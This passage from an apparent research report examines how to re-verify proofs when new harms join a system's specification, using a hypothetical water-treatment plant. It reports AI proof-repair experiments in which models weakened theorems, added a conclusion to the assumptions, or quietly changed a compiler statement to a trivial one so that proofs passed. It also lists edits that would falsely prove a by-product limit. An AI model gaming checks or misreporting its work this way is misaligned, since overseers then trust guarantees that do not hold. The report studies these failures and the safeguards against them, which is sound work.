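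If the by-product limit forces the operator to replace the controller, the old promises need new proofs for S′. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool for this situation that verifies a changed network using the case tree from the original one.

The worked example for IVAN is a network with two inputs and four neurons. Verifying it from scratch takes nine rough bounds. Four are too loose, so the verifier splits those cases, and the other five settle the cases that remain. After a small change to the weights, one bound each is usually enough to settle the same five cases again, so a verifier that starts from them needs five bounds. IVAN also measures how much each split improved the bounds the first time, and deletes the splits that barely helped. In the example it deletes the first split, which leaves three cases, and three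 bounds are enough to verify the changed network. If a bound doesn't settle a case, IVAN splits the case further, favouring neurons that were useful before.

A badly chosen tree can slow verification but can't produce a false proof. Every split includes both the active and the inactive case, so the leaves cover all possible inputs whatever the weights are.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, verifying the claim that slight changes to the pixels never change the classification. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast (geometric mean) as a similar verifier starting from scratch. It was 3.8 times as fast on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43, because IVAN had cut a tree of 345 cases down to 28.

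The gain depends on how much the network has changed. The table covers the five image networks:

| Change to the weights | Speed-up | Networks on which IVAN was slower than starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 1.87 to 4.43 | 0 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.25 to 2.02 | 0 |
| Random changes of 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 | 0 |
| Random changes of 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 | 1 |
| Random changes of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 | 4 |

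The lower rows are probably the better guide for an operator who retrains a controller to avoid by-products, because that retraining is meant to change the network's behaviour, whereas rounding weights to make a network smaller or faster is meant to preserve it. Ugare and colleagues point out that even the 2% change alters a network more than ordinary fine-tuning does, so a light retraining might still benefit from incremental verification. If the operator also gives the controller a by-product sensor, the network gains an input, and IVAN does not cover that case because it requires the original and updated networks to have the same architecture.

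### Reusing conflicts when the question changes

Adding a harm often doesn't change the controller, only what the operator has to prove about it. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. Earlier research on verifying neural networks had mostly dealt with changes to the network instead.

The method deals with *queries*. A query is the question of whether any input in a range X makes a given network produce an output in a set Y of undesired outputs. In the plant, X might be tank levels 1 to 19 at flow 6, and Y any dose below 3, which is too little to disinfect the water at that flow.

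While answering a query, the verifier saves *conflicts*. A conflict is a combination of active and inactive neurons that cannot occur together with an input in X and an output in Y. For example, if "neuron 1 inactive, neuron 2 active" is a conflict, then in a later query the verifier can drop any case that contains this combination without computing a bound. When a case has neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 undecided, the verifier can set neuron 2 to inactive, which makes the next bound tighter.

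A saved conflict is sound for a later query if the network is the same, the new input range lies within the old one, and the new set of undesired outputs lies within the old set. If the conflict failed in the later query, some input in the new range would produce both the forbidden combination and an undesired output. That input would also lie in the old range, and its output in the old undesired set, so the conflict would have failed in the original query too, which contradicts the earlier result.

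This setting is closer to a growing harm list than IVAN's is, because S stays fixed while the specification changes. But a new harm enlarges the set of undesired outputs, so the condition fails. If doses above 4 now count as undesired because of by-products, the old conflicts still apply only to doses below 3. They rule out combinations that lead to too little chlorine, but can't be used to rule out combinations that lead to too much. The condition holds when the operator relaxes a limit or asks about fewer tank levels.

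Some conflicts would still hold. If no input in X can make neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active at the same time, that remains true whatever the operator calls harmful. A verifier could keep such conflicts if it recorded why each one arose, but Elsaleh and colleagues did not test this. An operator could also start with a wider set of undesired outputs than the law requires, so that later harms fall inside it. Like a pessimistic world model, this takes foresight and makes the first proof harder.

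Elsaleh and colleagues ran three tests with Marabou, an established verifier, and compared it with and without saved conflicts. All three varied only the input range:

- For 1,000 images of digits, Marabou searched for the largest change to the pixels that leaves the classification intact. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35.
- For a spacecraft-docking controller, it checked the conditions of a safety certificate and divided the input range whenever a query ran out of time. On the 491 queries that needed dividing, the average fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92.
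- For images of traffic signs, it looked for a small set of pixels that fixes the classification. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse, and the final sets were about 0.5% smaller with reuse.

The docking test suggests that when a harm is new, conflicts are most useful for retrying a proof that timed out. No old conflict helps with the first attempt to prove the by-product clause, but if that attempt runs out of time, the verifier can divide the tank levels into smaller ranges and reuse all the conflicts it found.

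### Sharing proofs between related properties

Some verifiers push a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and track the values each layer can produce. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* that quite different input ranges often produce overlapping regions after a few layers. If the verifier has already proved that everything in some region of the second layer leads to an acceptable output, it can stop once the values a new range produces at that layer all fall inside that region. They call such a region a *template*.

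One test checked whether an attacker could change a digit's classification by altering a patch of 2 × 2 pixels anywhere in the image. A patch can go in 729 places, and each needs its own proof. On one network, templates from a single proof about small changes to all the pixels covered 94% of these patches, and the verification time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. The speed-up was between 1.2 and 2 times across all the patch tests and between 1.6 and 2.9 times for rotated images.

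More reuse sometimes made verification slower. Dividing the image into four parts, each with its own templates, raised coverage to 95%, but creating and comparing the templates took so long that the total time rose to 3.49 seconds, well above the time without sharing.

Every test checked only that the classification stayed the same. Even so, this kind of verification seems better suited to new harms than reusing conflicts is, because the ranges it computes do not depend on which outputs are undesired. Suppose the verifier has found that, at flow 6, the controller's dose always lies between 3.1 and 3.8, and the operator used that range to prove that the dose is at least 3. If the operator saved the range, they can also use it to prove that the dose never exceeds 4, without another pass through the network. If the range were 3.1 to 4.6, they would need a tighter analysis to tell whether the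 dose can exceed 4, since such ranges are usually wider than the values the network produces.

### Cached results in program verifiers

Verifiers for ordinary programs reuse results more simply, by skipping checks that a change cannot have affected. In the programming language Dafny, programmers write specifications next to the code, and a verifier checks them in the background. *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2014) describes how the language's editor computes a checksum, a short number that changes when the text does, for each part of the program and for everything that part depends on. If the checksum is unchanged, the editor reuses the old result.

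Leino and Wüstholz (2015), in *Fine-Grained Caching of Verification Results*, extended caching to single statements. One of their examples resembles adding a new kind of harm. A method sorts an array of colours, and its specification requires only that the result be in order, so a method that made every item red would also pass. The programmer later adds a requirement that the sorted array contain the same items as the original. The verifier then checks the method for the new requirement only. It does not repeat successful checks in the rest of the program, because code that relied on the weaker specification can also rely on the stronger one. The programmer still has to supply a suitable loop invariant for the method.

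Changing a shared definition requires much more re-verification. In an example from the 2014 paper, one edit to a small function forces the verifier to re-check the entire program, because every other part depends on that function. If an operator defined "harm" once and used that definition in every specification, each addition to the list of harms would also force a full re-check. Writing each harm as a separate clause keeps the cached results for the old ones.

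Leino and Wüstholz measured the time saved by incremental verification in eight recorded sessions in which experts worked on programs of several hundred lines. Reusing results for unchanged parts made verification more than ten times as fast in many sessions, and caching single statements cut the time by a further 17% on average. In one case, an edit to a function affected many of its callers, and statement-level caching cut the time from 28 seconds to 14. In another session, it made no significant difference, apparently because a single check that the verifier couldn't skip took most of the time.

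The tenfold figure is the largest average gain in these tests, but it is measured against a verifier that re-checks the whole program after every small edit, and most edits affected one method. Caching would help much less with a new invariant in seL4, because no cache contains results for a claim that nobody has checked.

### Probabilistic models

When a certificate bounds a probability, a verifier can save a formula instead of a number. Suppose that on any day when the plant's tank is nearly full, it overflows with probability a, drains to a safe level with probability b, and otherwise stays nearly full. The probability x that it overflows before it drains satisfies

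*x = a + (1 − a − b)x,* which gives *x = a / (a + b).*

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.249, x is 0.4%. If new measurements give a = 0.002 and b = 0.248, the operator substitutes these values and gets 0.8% without analysing the model again.

If the modellers add a variable that distinguishes wet days from dry ones, two unknown probabilities replace x. The old formula still works if a and b are the same in both kinds of weather, which is the lumpability condition again. If either differs between wet and dry days, the verifier generally has to derive a new formula from the larger model.

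Another method groups states that can all reach one another. After a change, the verifier re-solves the affected group and any groups that lead into it, and keeps its results for the rest. This suits a process that moves through stages and never goes back, such as a start-up sequence. A water plant returns to the same states for years, so nearly all its states form one group, which the verifier must re-solve after any change.

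### Proofs that fail after irrelevant changes

Automatic provers sometimes fail to re-prove a claim that has not changed, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. Dafny and similar tools pass their claims to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. A claim is proved if the solver shows that nothing could make its negation true. Solvers use rules of thumb to guide the search, and a change with no logical significance, such as renaming a variable or reordering the facts, can make the search so much longer that the solver runs out of time on a claim it had proved in seconds.

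*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool that measures this instability by rewriting a query in many equivalent ways and recording how often the solver still succeeds. Of 17,043 queries from existing verification projects, 2.6% were unstable on the newest solver at the time, and up to 5.0% in single projects. At the average rate, a system with 1,000 automatically proved claims would have about 26 that might fail after an unrelated edit. Tracing the cause of one such failure by hand can take an expert days.

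Adding a harm variable is likely to cause this instability, because it brings definitions and equations that the old proofs don't need but the solver may have to search through. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability they studied to such irrelevant facts. They propose filtering out facts that seem unrelated to a claim before the solver starts. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues later presented a tool that diagnoses and repairs individual failures.

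The most direct test of extra facts showed a milder effect. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports running Mariposa on four projects written for Verus, a newer verifier for the Rust language, with different amounts of background information. With more background facts, instability rose slightly in most of the projects and fell in one. In a project with 363 queries, the number of unstable queries rose from zero to one. Verus programs tend to be more stable than programs written for comparable tools, so an operator who can choose a verifier can avoid much of the problem.

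A query's difficulty seems to matter more. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) generated 60,000 versions of queries by changing only the order of the statements, and ran two widely used solvers on them. Among randomly chosen queries, between 0% and 9% were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the queries. Among queries selected for being hard, up to 29% were unstable. The hard claims in a verified system took the most work to prove, so losing their proofs would waste the most work. Reordering can also save time, since some queries that took many minutes in their original order took almost no time in a better one.

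Instability affects only the search for a proof, so an operator who has stored a complete certificate can still re-check it. But many SMT-based tools save only the verdict, so they have to prove an old claim again to re-check it. Caching also helped in the recorded Dafny sessions, where it prevented most timeouts by leaving the solver fewer claims to prove again.

### How much of the total cost a faster search can save

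The tests cover only part of what an operator would have to do. They vary weights, input ranges and specifications, but rarely add a state variable. Most have no world model, because a claim about how a network classifies an image doesn't require a model of the physical world. The docking certificate does concern a physical process, the motion of a spacecraft, but nobody added a new quantity to its state, such as the amount of exhaust that settles on the other craft. The networks in the IVAN tests had between 300 and about 9,500 neurons, while large language models have billions of weights. The measured speed-ups are therefore weak evidence of how much proof work a new harm would require in a large AI system.

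They also measure computing time alone. Suppose proof search makes up a share f of the total re-verification cost, and a new method makes it s times as fast. The saving, as a share of the total, is

*f × (1 − 1/s).*

If proof search is 40% of the cost, a tenfold speed-up reduces that part from 40 to 4 and saves 36% of the total. The other 60% (modelling, measurement, the argument over limits, review and approval) stays as it was. The shares in this table are invented, while 1.35 and 1.92 are the speed-ups from conflict reuse:

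| Speed-up of proof search | Total saved if search is 10% of the cost | If it is 40% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| 1.92 | 4.8% | 19.2% | 38.3% |
| 10 | 9% | 36% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 40% | 80% |

At a share of 40%, an unlimited speed-up saves only 4% more of the original cost than a tenfold one. The same limit applies to AI systems that write or repair proofs, unless they also do some of the modelling and review. Nobody has measured the actual share for a harm list, though the trihalomethane case suggests it can be small.

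The formula assumes that the slower search would have finished eventually. Often it doesn't finish in the time the operator has, and then a speed-up determines whether there is a certificate. In the digit test, reusing saved conflicts raised the number of images for which Marabou found an answer within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000, leaving 815 unresolved.

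## Experiments with AI systems that repair proofs

The proofs of seL4 and CompCert took people years, but AI systems now find far harder proofs in weeks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The proof is about 17 million lines long in the proof language Lean. Five days later, other Anthropic researchers published a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

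Checking the proof took much less time than finding it. Two independent programs accepted the original version in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Nobody had to read the proof to check it. Alpöge called his own code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", as quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, but messy code doesn't make the theorem less certain. Searching for a hard proof can still be expensive. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* puts the cost of OpenAI's work in September on part of another famous problem at $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems running in parallel.

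The Riemann hypothesis is easier to work with than a list of harms in one respect, because its statement doesn't change. Experts had already vetted a version of it in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, so nobody had to decide what to prove. The operator of the hypothetical water plant has to write a new clause about by-products and keep the old proofs valid while the model they refer to changes. Researchers have tested AI systems on parts of that task in much smaller experiments.

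### Broken proofs of true theorems

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote short Lean programs without changing what they compute, then checked whether the original proofs still worked unchanged. Their benchmark, RefactorProof, contains 458 rewritten programs based on 185 tasks. For each one, Lean verified that the old and new programs always give the same output, so every theorem stayed true and only its proof could fail.

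One of the rewrites moves the body of a function into a new helper function, which the original function then calls. Proofs often start by replacing a function's name with its definition. After the rewrite, the definition is only a call to the helper, so the next step of the proof cannot find the formula it was written for.

On average, proofs written by people still passed after 4.3% of such structural changes, and proofs by three specialised AI provers after 13% to 27%. Mandiga and Li then tried three simple edits, chosen in advance, that add the helper's name to a step already in the proof. These edits repaired 51 of the 54 human-written proofs they could be applied to, and 58 of the 85 AI-written ones. The typical edit changed one line.

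The number of broken proofs is therefore a poor measure of the work needed to fix them, as the 685 breakages in seL4 also suggested. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to Mathlib, a library of 1.9 million lines, often break code that depends on it, but that the vast majority of repairs are as simple as updating a name.

Mandiga and Li warn that their results do not measure maintenance cost. The simple edits left 30 proofs broken, which they did not go on to re-prove. The programs are also short, and the AI provers were small open models that proved only 14% to 16% of the original tasks in five tries. Current leading models would probably do better at both proving and repairing.

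Choosing a more robust style of proof gives only limited protection. Some AI-written proofs first state that the function equals a certain formula, which Lean confirms by calculation. These proofs survived the structural changes in all six tasks where they occurred, while other proofs survived in 6 of 31 tasks. But when the rewrite changed the formula itself, for example from a + b to b + a, they failed in all three tasks. Proofs that relied on Lean's automatic simplifier survived those rewrites in 17 of 19 tasks. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an operator who doesn't know what the next change will be can't write proofs that are safe from every change.

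### Accepted repairs that changed the theorem

RefactorProof kept the theorem fixed. An AI system that can edit a whole file can also make a failing proof pass by changing the claims in the file. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4.

They collected twelve broken proofs from four of their own projects. Six were real failures from the projects' history, and the researchers made the other six by deleting working proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to repair each proof without changing anything else. It tried each one three times under five sets of conditions, which makes 180 runs:

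| What the AI could edit | Attempts | When it saw Isabelle's error message | Valid repairs | Accepted by Isabelle after forbidden changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 1 | Never | 22 of 36 | 0 |
| Whole file | 1 | From the start | 24 of 36 | 0 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | From the start | 31 of 36 | 3 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | After its first failure | 32 of 36 | 3 |
| Proof body only | Up to 4 | From the start | 29 of 36 | 0 |

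Of the 144 repairs Isabelle accepted, 138 were valid. In the other six, the AI had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. In one, it added the theorem's conclusion to its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. In the other five, it deleted text around the proof. Isabelle correctly accepted all six files, because every theorem in them followed from its assumptions.

All six forbidden changes happened when the AI could edit the whole file and retry after a failure. They made up 8.7% of the 69 repairs accepted under those conditions. Restricting the AI to the proof body prevented them, but it produced two fewer valid repairs than the matching whole-file condition and used the model slightly more. Woodcock and colleagues recommend that restriction as the default. The experiment covered only twelve proofs and one model, so it can't establish how common forbidden changes are elsewhere,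 but it does show that a successful build is not enough evidence of a successful repair.

With up to four attempts, the AI repaired the artificially broken proofs every time, but it succeeded in only 11 to 14 of 18 runs on the real failures, which are closer to what an operator would face. There was one real failure that it never repaired. More attempts mostly made it more reliable on proofs it could already repair some of the time.

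### Specification drift

A single forbidden change is easy to spot if someone compares the file before and after. Over months of work, many small edits can add up to *specification drift*, a gradual change in what the theorems guarantee, without anyone having decided to change it.

Woodcock and colleagues found a case in another of their own projects, which closely resembles the invented plant. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for two connected water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the controller adjusts the pump at regular intervals. The project began with nine files of definitions and theorem statements, and ten of the theorems had no proofs. The researchers worked on the proofs with ChatGPT through 59 versions, 36 of which failed to build. They ended with sixteen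 files that Isabelle accepted, with no gaps in the proofs.

They then compared the result with the original files and found that 16 of the 100 original definitions and theorems had changed materially. Some of these changes were necessary, such as defining terms that the first version had left open. Others weakened the guarantee. The original safety requirement kept the water strictly below the tank's capacity, but the new one allowed it to reach capacity, and the monitoring program now reported a full tank as OK. In the invented plant, the same edit would turn "below level 20" into "at most level 20", which would no longer rule anything out because the model has no level above 20.

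The main theorem had changed even more. It was meant to establish that the tanks never overflow, that the lower tank settles near its target level in time, that it stays there, and that the system performs acceptably for enough of the time. The new version proved only that the tanks never overflow and assumed the other three requirements. Any statement follows from itself, so the theorem was valid, but it gave no evidence that the controller met them. A public version of the theorem still had "end-to-end assurance" in its name.

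Two reports from 2026 describe similar problems in larger projects, along with large savings. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports that the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in about 96 hours for one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler. Claude Code used the proof of a closely related pass as a template, and that proof had taken experts several months. Paraskevopoulou did not record how many hours people spent supervising Claude Code, so the saving in human work is unknown.

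Part of the proof was supposed to show that a program that runs forever still does so after translation. The standard statement uses *fuel*, a limit on how many steps a program may take. If the original program runs out of fuel, the translated program must also run out when given at least as much. But this pass can reduce the number of steps a program takes. A simple function call takes three steps before translation and two after, so the translated program may finish with the same amount of fuel.

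The AI changed the formal statement instead of reporting the problem. It in effect deleted the words "at least as much" and gave the translated program no fuel. The remaining statement was trivially true, because a program given no fuel always runs out. No one noticed the change until the proof of the top-level theorem needed the missing part. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate.

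### An invariant that a new feature made false

Of these cases, the one in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) is the closest to adding a feedback variable. A new feature made an old invariant false, and an AI system helped to replace that invariant.

CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. It groups objects by age and usually saves time by examining only the young ones. Its original proof relied on the invariant that no older object points to a younger one, which held as long as programs could not modify existing objects. Once they can, an old object may point to a young one, and a collector that doesn't examine old objects could discard the young one while it is still in use. The extended collector therefore keeps a list of such pointers.

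OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, proposed a new invariant that every pointer from an older object to a younger one is on the list. Wang judged this to be the right condition, and Codex then updated the proofs to include it. This took 59.3 hours of active work over twelve days and 415 prompts from people, about one every nine minutes. The total effort was larger, because people had already spent more than a year writing the new data structures and some of the proofs.

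Wang let Codex add or change lemmas freely but required discussion before any change to a definition. Codex could add an assumption to the specification only if there was evidence that the program needed it. Two days after the proof assistant accepted the main theorem, an audit found that the collector's specification still assumed the old invariant, which was left over from the original proof. The collector's guarantee would have excluded the situations that the extension was meant to cover. About a fifth of the prompts came in the last three days, which were spent on the audit and clean-up.

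A leftover assumption could do the same in the water plant. If the modellers added organic matter but left in some definition the assumption that its level is always 0, all the old proofs would pass, but the guarantee would not apply on days when the river is dirty.

### A weakened by-product definition in the water plant

The by-product clause Q can drift in the same way. In the simpler formula, the by-product band is the tank level times the dose, divided by 10, rounded down and capped at 9. Q requires the band to be at most 7. If the controller sometimes sets dose 5 when the tank is at level 17, the band is 8, so Q is false and cannot be proved.

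The operator asks an AI system to make the proof pass and lets it edit every file. It could do so with any of these edits:

| Edit | Why Q becomes provable |
|---|---|
| Cap the band at 7 instead of 9 | No state can have a band above 7 |
| Divide by 12 instead of 10 | Even at level 19 and dose 5, the result rounds down to 7 |
| Assume that the tank never rises above level 15 | At level 15 and dose 5, the result rounds down to 7 |

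The proof checker would accept the new proof in each case, because Q follows from the edited definitions or assumptions. The file would still contain the sentence "the by-product band never exceeds 7". The controller would behave as before, so the water customers drink would not change.

One easy test is to try to prove Q for a deliberately bad controller, which always sets dose 5 and lets the tank fill to level 19. The proof must fail under the original definition, since the band is 9. It succeeds under each of the edited versions, which shows that something has changed. Woodcock and colleagues mention a tool, TLA-Prover, that uses a related test to reject invariants that rule nothing out.

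The test cannot determine whether the change was wrong. Dividing by 12 might be a correction if new measurements showed fewer by-products in the water than the old formula predicted. The edit would look the same in the file either way, so judging it requires the measurements.

### Locked statements and edit contracts

The most direct protection against drift is to keep the statement where the AI can't change it. Lean's Comparator tool does this by using a trusted file for the statement and a separate file for the AI's proof. According to Lean's page for the tool, it confirms that the proof establishes the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's checker. The Lean reference manual recommends such measures for high-risk cases, and gives unaligned AI as an example.

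According to the communities' joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), mathematicians put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Such care is needed because, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains, it is easy to write a complicated statement, name it after the Riemann hypothesis, and prove something else.

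Locking a statement prevents later changes but does not correct errors already in it. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis was worth locking because experts had checked it against a conjecture whose statement mathematicians had agreed on for over a century. An operator who locks the first definition of by-products may lock in a mistake.

Adding a harm also requires changing some definitions, so an operator can't lock everything. Woodcock and colleagues use *edit contracts*, which list the parts of a project that a repair may change. A separate program compares the old and new versions byte by byte and rejects the repair if anything outside those parts differs. To be accepted, a repair must pass both this comparison and the proof checker.

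The researchers used edit contracts to rebuild the two-tank project within its original nine files. They worked through the ten unfinished proofs in order, and each accepted version became the protected starting point for the next. Where a proof required new definitions, they wrote a broader contract that explicitly allowed them. The contract for the last step, for example, allowed changes to four files.

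All ten proofs now pass, but the final theorem assumes that the sequence of tank levels over time meets certain conditions, including a strict safety condition. The researchers have not yet proved that the controller always produces such sequences, and they recorded this in the project as a separate open problem. The rebuilt project therefore guarantees less than a reader might infer from ten completed proofs.

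For the water plant, a contract could let the AI add the by-product variable, its formula and Q, while protecting everything that the old clauses depend on. That would be enough if the by-product variable is an observer variable. Organic matter is harder, because someone has to decide whether "dose" in the old disinfection clause means the pump setting or the chlorine left in the water. The contract must then allow a change to an old definition. Comparing the files can confirm that only this definition changed, but a person has to judge whether meeting the disinfection clause still keeps bacteria out of the water.

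### Planned proof databases

Contracts of this kind compare text. The proof database that Safeguarded AI plans to build would instead store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects. As Ammann describes it, the database could reject a change that lacks the required proofs. When two changes conflict, it would identify the constraint they violate, whereas ordinary version control only marks the lines that differ. It would also store certificates with the world models they apply to, and counterexamples for certificates that fail.

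This could save an operator a lot of bookkeeping. Suppose one team adds by-products to the model while another adds late flood warnings. Each team could work on its own copy, and the database would re-check only what the merge affected. If each new clause held only under a different version of the controller, the merge would fail and the database would report which clause was now unproved.

The plan helps less when a definition changes, because every theorem that uses the definition then needs attention, as the Dafny example showed. The database would also accept the weakened version of Q, since the theorems it stores are true only relative to the stored definitions. Ammann's programme therefore funds separate tools to help people audit specifications, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

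### Effects on the re-verification bill

AI reduces the work of re-proving more than any other part of re-verification. The compiler proof took days, while a similar one had taken months, and later models are stronger. Re-checking already took little work, and AI can probably make many of the small repairs it requires.

AI can also draft models and specifications. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads requirements in ordinary language, writes a formal model and proves that the model is consistent with them. When a proof fails, the agent may change the proof or the model, whereas most AI provers change only the proof. In tests on 27 systems with an average of 182 proof obligations each, it proved 97.9% of the obligations and took about 74 minutes per system. An operator could use a similar agent to draft M′ and P′ in an afternoon.

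A system that is allowed to change the model can also make it fit the proof. Wang and colleagues describe a rival tool's model of an algorithm that finds the smallest value in a list. The model passed an automatic check but was correct only when the smallest value was 3. The researchers therefore scored how well models met the written requirements, in addition to counting proofs. Neither measure could reveal a mistake in the requirements themselves.

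Validating a model of the water plant requires river samples from different seasons, and AI cannot shorten the time needed to collect them. Choosing what to limit is just as hard to automate. EPA's dispute with the utilities over trihalomethanes, for example, did not depend on a proof.

Human review could take less work or more. Statements and definitions are far shorter than proofs, as Wang points out in the garbage-collector report, so reviewers who trust the checker have much less to read. But they have to read it more carefully, because an AI system told to make a proof pass may have changed a single digit. If proofs take less work to produce, operators may also revise their systems more often, and each revision brings new definitions to review. Mathlib requires human review of every contribution, and Baanen and colleagues describe the effort to keep up as the library grows.

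None of these experiments required a regulator or customer to approve the result, so they provide no evidence that AI makes renewed approval cheaper.

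## A decision model of when re-verification cost delays adding a harm

One argument holds that the remaining cost of re-verification quietly discourages people from revising the list of harms:

1. Each revision has a large fixed cost.
2. The party that pays for it is often not the party that suffers the harm.
3. Leaving a harm out breaks no existing certificate, so nobody is alerted.
4. Operators therefore add harms late or never.

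Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that any costly safety measure gives people an incentive to disregard it. No one has yet observed an operator of a verified AI system making this choice. A simple model can still distinguish the delay a careful operator would accept from the delay caused by ignoring other people's losses.

### How long a careful operator waits

Suppose people recognise new harms from the water plant at a steady rate of a per year, and each one costs h per year while it is unlisted. A revision costs F however many harms it adds. If the operator revises the list every T years, each revision adds aT harms, which have waited T/2 years on average. Waiting therefore costs aT × h × T/2 per cycle, or ahT/2 per year. With the cost of the revisions themselves, the yearly total is

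*F/T + ahT/2.*

Waiting longer lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −F/T² + ah/2, equals zero, which gives

*T = √(2F/(ah)).*

All the figures in this table are invented. The first row assumes that F is $2 million, that people recognise two harms a year, and that each costs $0.5 million a year while unlisted. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

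| Case | Years between revisions | Cost of revisions ($ million a year) | Cost of unlisted harms ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator bears all the harm | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The operator bears a quarter of the harm | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Proof search, 40% of F, becomes free | 1.55 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| F falls a hundredfold | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The wait is proportional to the square root of F, so F has to fall by three quarters to halve the wait. In this example, making proof search free would shorten the wait by less than a quarter.

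The formula leaves out the time, L years, that a revision takes once begun. This delay keeps every harm unlisted L years longer, which adds ahL to the yearly cost whatever T is. If revisions took five years, as EPA's trihalomethane rule did, the plant's unlisted harms would cost an extra $5 million a year, more than the total in any row of the table. So slow measurement and argument could easily matter more than the fixed cost.

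Economists have long studied decisions of this kind. Bertola and Caballero's *Kinked Adjustment Costs and Aggregate Dynamics* (1990) reviews models in which doing nothing is free but even a small adjustment costs a fixed amount. A shop that pays a fixed charge per order places large orders at long intervals, and a firm that pays a "menu cost" to change its prices changes them rarely and by a lot. Baumol's 1952 model of how people manage cash, which the paper cites, leads to the same square root.

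Many of these models use a trigger instead of a calendar. In the plant's case, the operator would revise when the unlisted harms together cost $2 million a year, as much as four ordinary harms. A newly discovered harm that costs $5 million a year would pass the trigger on its own, so a careful operator would revise immediately and include the smaller harms. According to *Inflation and the Distortion of Relative Prices* (2026), the trigger in a standard menu-cost model rises with the fixed cost and approaches zero as that cost does.

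F varies greatly, as the half person-year for CompCert and the unfinished eight-year effort on seL4 suggest. Some evidence indicates that verification teams limit their updates. In *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012) describe verifying PikeOS, a kernel used in aircraft, while its developers kept changing it. At first the team copied every change into the version it was verifying, which took time away from the proofs. Later it stopped updating that version. These were changes to code, so the case supports the link between cost and rare revision but is not evidence that anybody left out a harm.

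### When other people bear the harm

In the table's first row, the operator bears all the harm and still waits two years, so delay alone does not show neglect. If the operator bears only a share s of the harm, the interval that minimizes its own cost is √(2F/(sah)), which is four years when s is a quarter. Waiting four years instead of two saves the operator money but raises the total cost to everyone from $2 million to $2.5 million a year. The part that falls on other people doubles, from $0.75 million to $1.5 million a year.

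With a share of 1%, the interval is 20 years. If the plant replaces its controller after 15 years, the operator never revises the list.

Whether the people who pay for revisions are also the people who could be injured depends on the system. Customers of a town-owned water utility pay for revisions through their bills and also drink the water. A company that sells control software to utilities in other countries may be harmed only through lawsuits or lost contracts.

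Making the operator liable for unlisted harms would raise s, but somebody must first measure the harm and trace it to the plant, which is difficult when nobody has modelled it. Liability may also fail when two parties each control part of the timing. *Security Patch Management* models a software vendor that chooses when to release security fixes and a firm that chooses when to install them, on schedules that may not line up. In the model, sharing the costs can lead both to adopt the schedule that is best overall, but liability alone cannot. A verified plant would have the same problem if a supplier revised the world model on one schedule and the operator sought renewed approval on another.

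### Small harms and harms to small groups

Some costs come with each harm and not with each revision. The operator has to measure the new harm, agree on a limit and prove the new clause. Call this cost g. It doesn't change the best interval, because the operator pays it once per harm on any schedule, but it determines which harms are worth adding at all. If a revision is going ahead anyway and the system has N years left to run, the operator gains from adding a harm only if

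*s × h × N > g.*

Suppose g is $0.3 million and N is 10 years. An operator that bears the full cost of a harm adds any harm that costs more than $30,000 a year, while one that bears a quarter adds only those that cost more than $120,000 a year. If late warnings cost customers on home dialysis $100,000 a year, the second operator never adds this harm, and the customers lose $1 million over ten years that spending $0.3 million would have prevented.

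Two equally serious harms can have very different chances of being added to the list, because g is usually higher for a feedback variable than for an observer variable.
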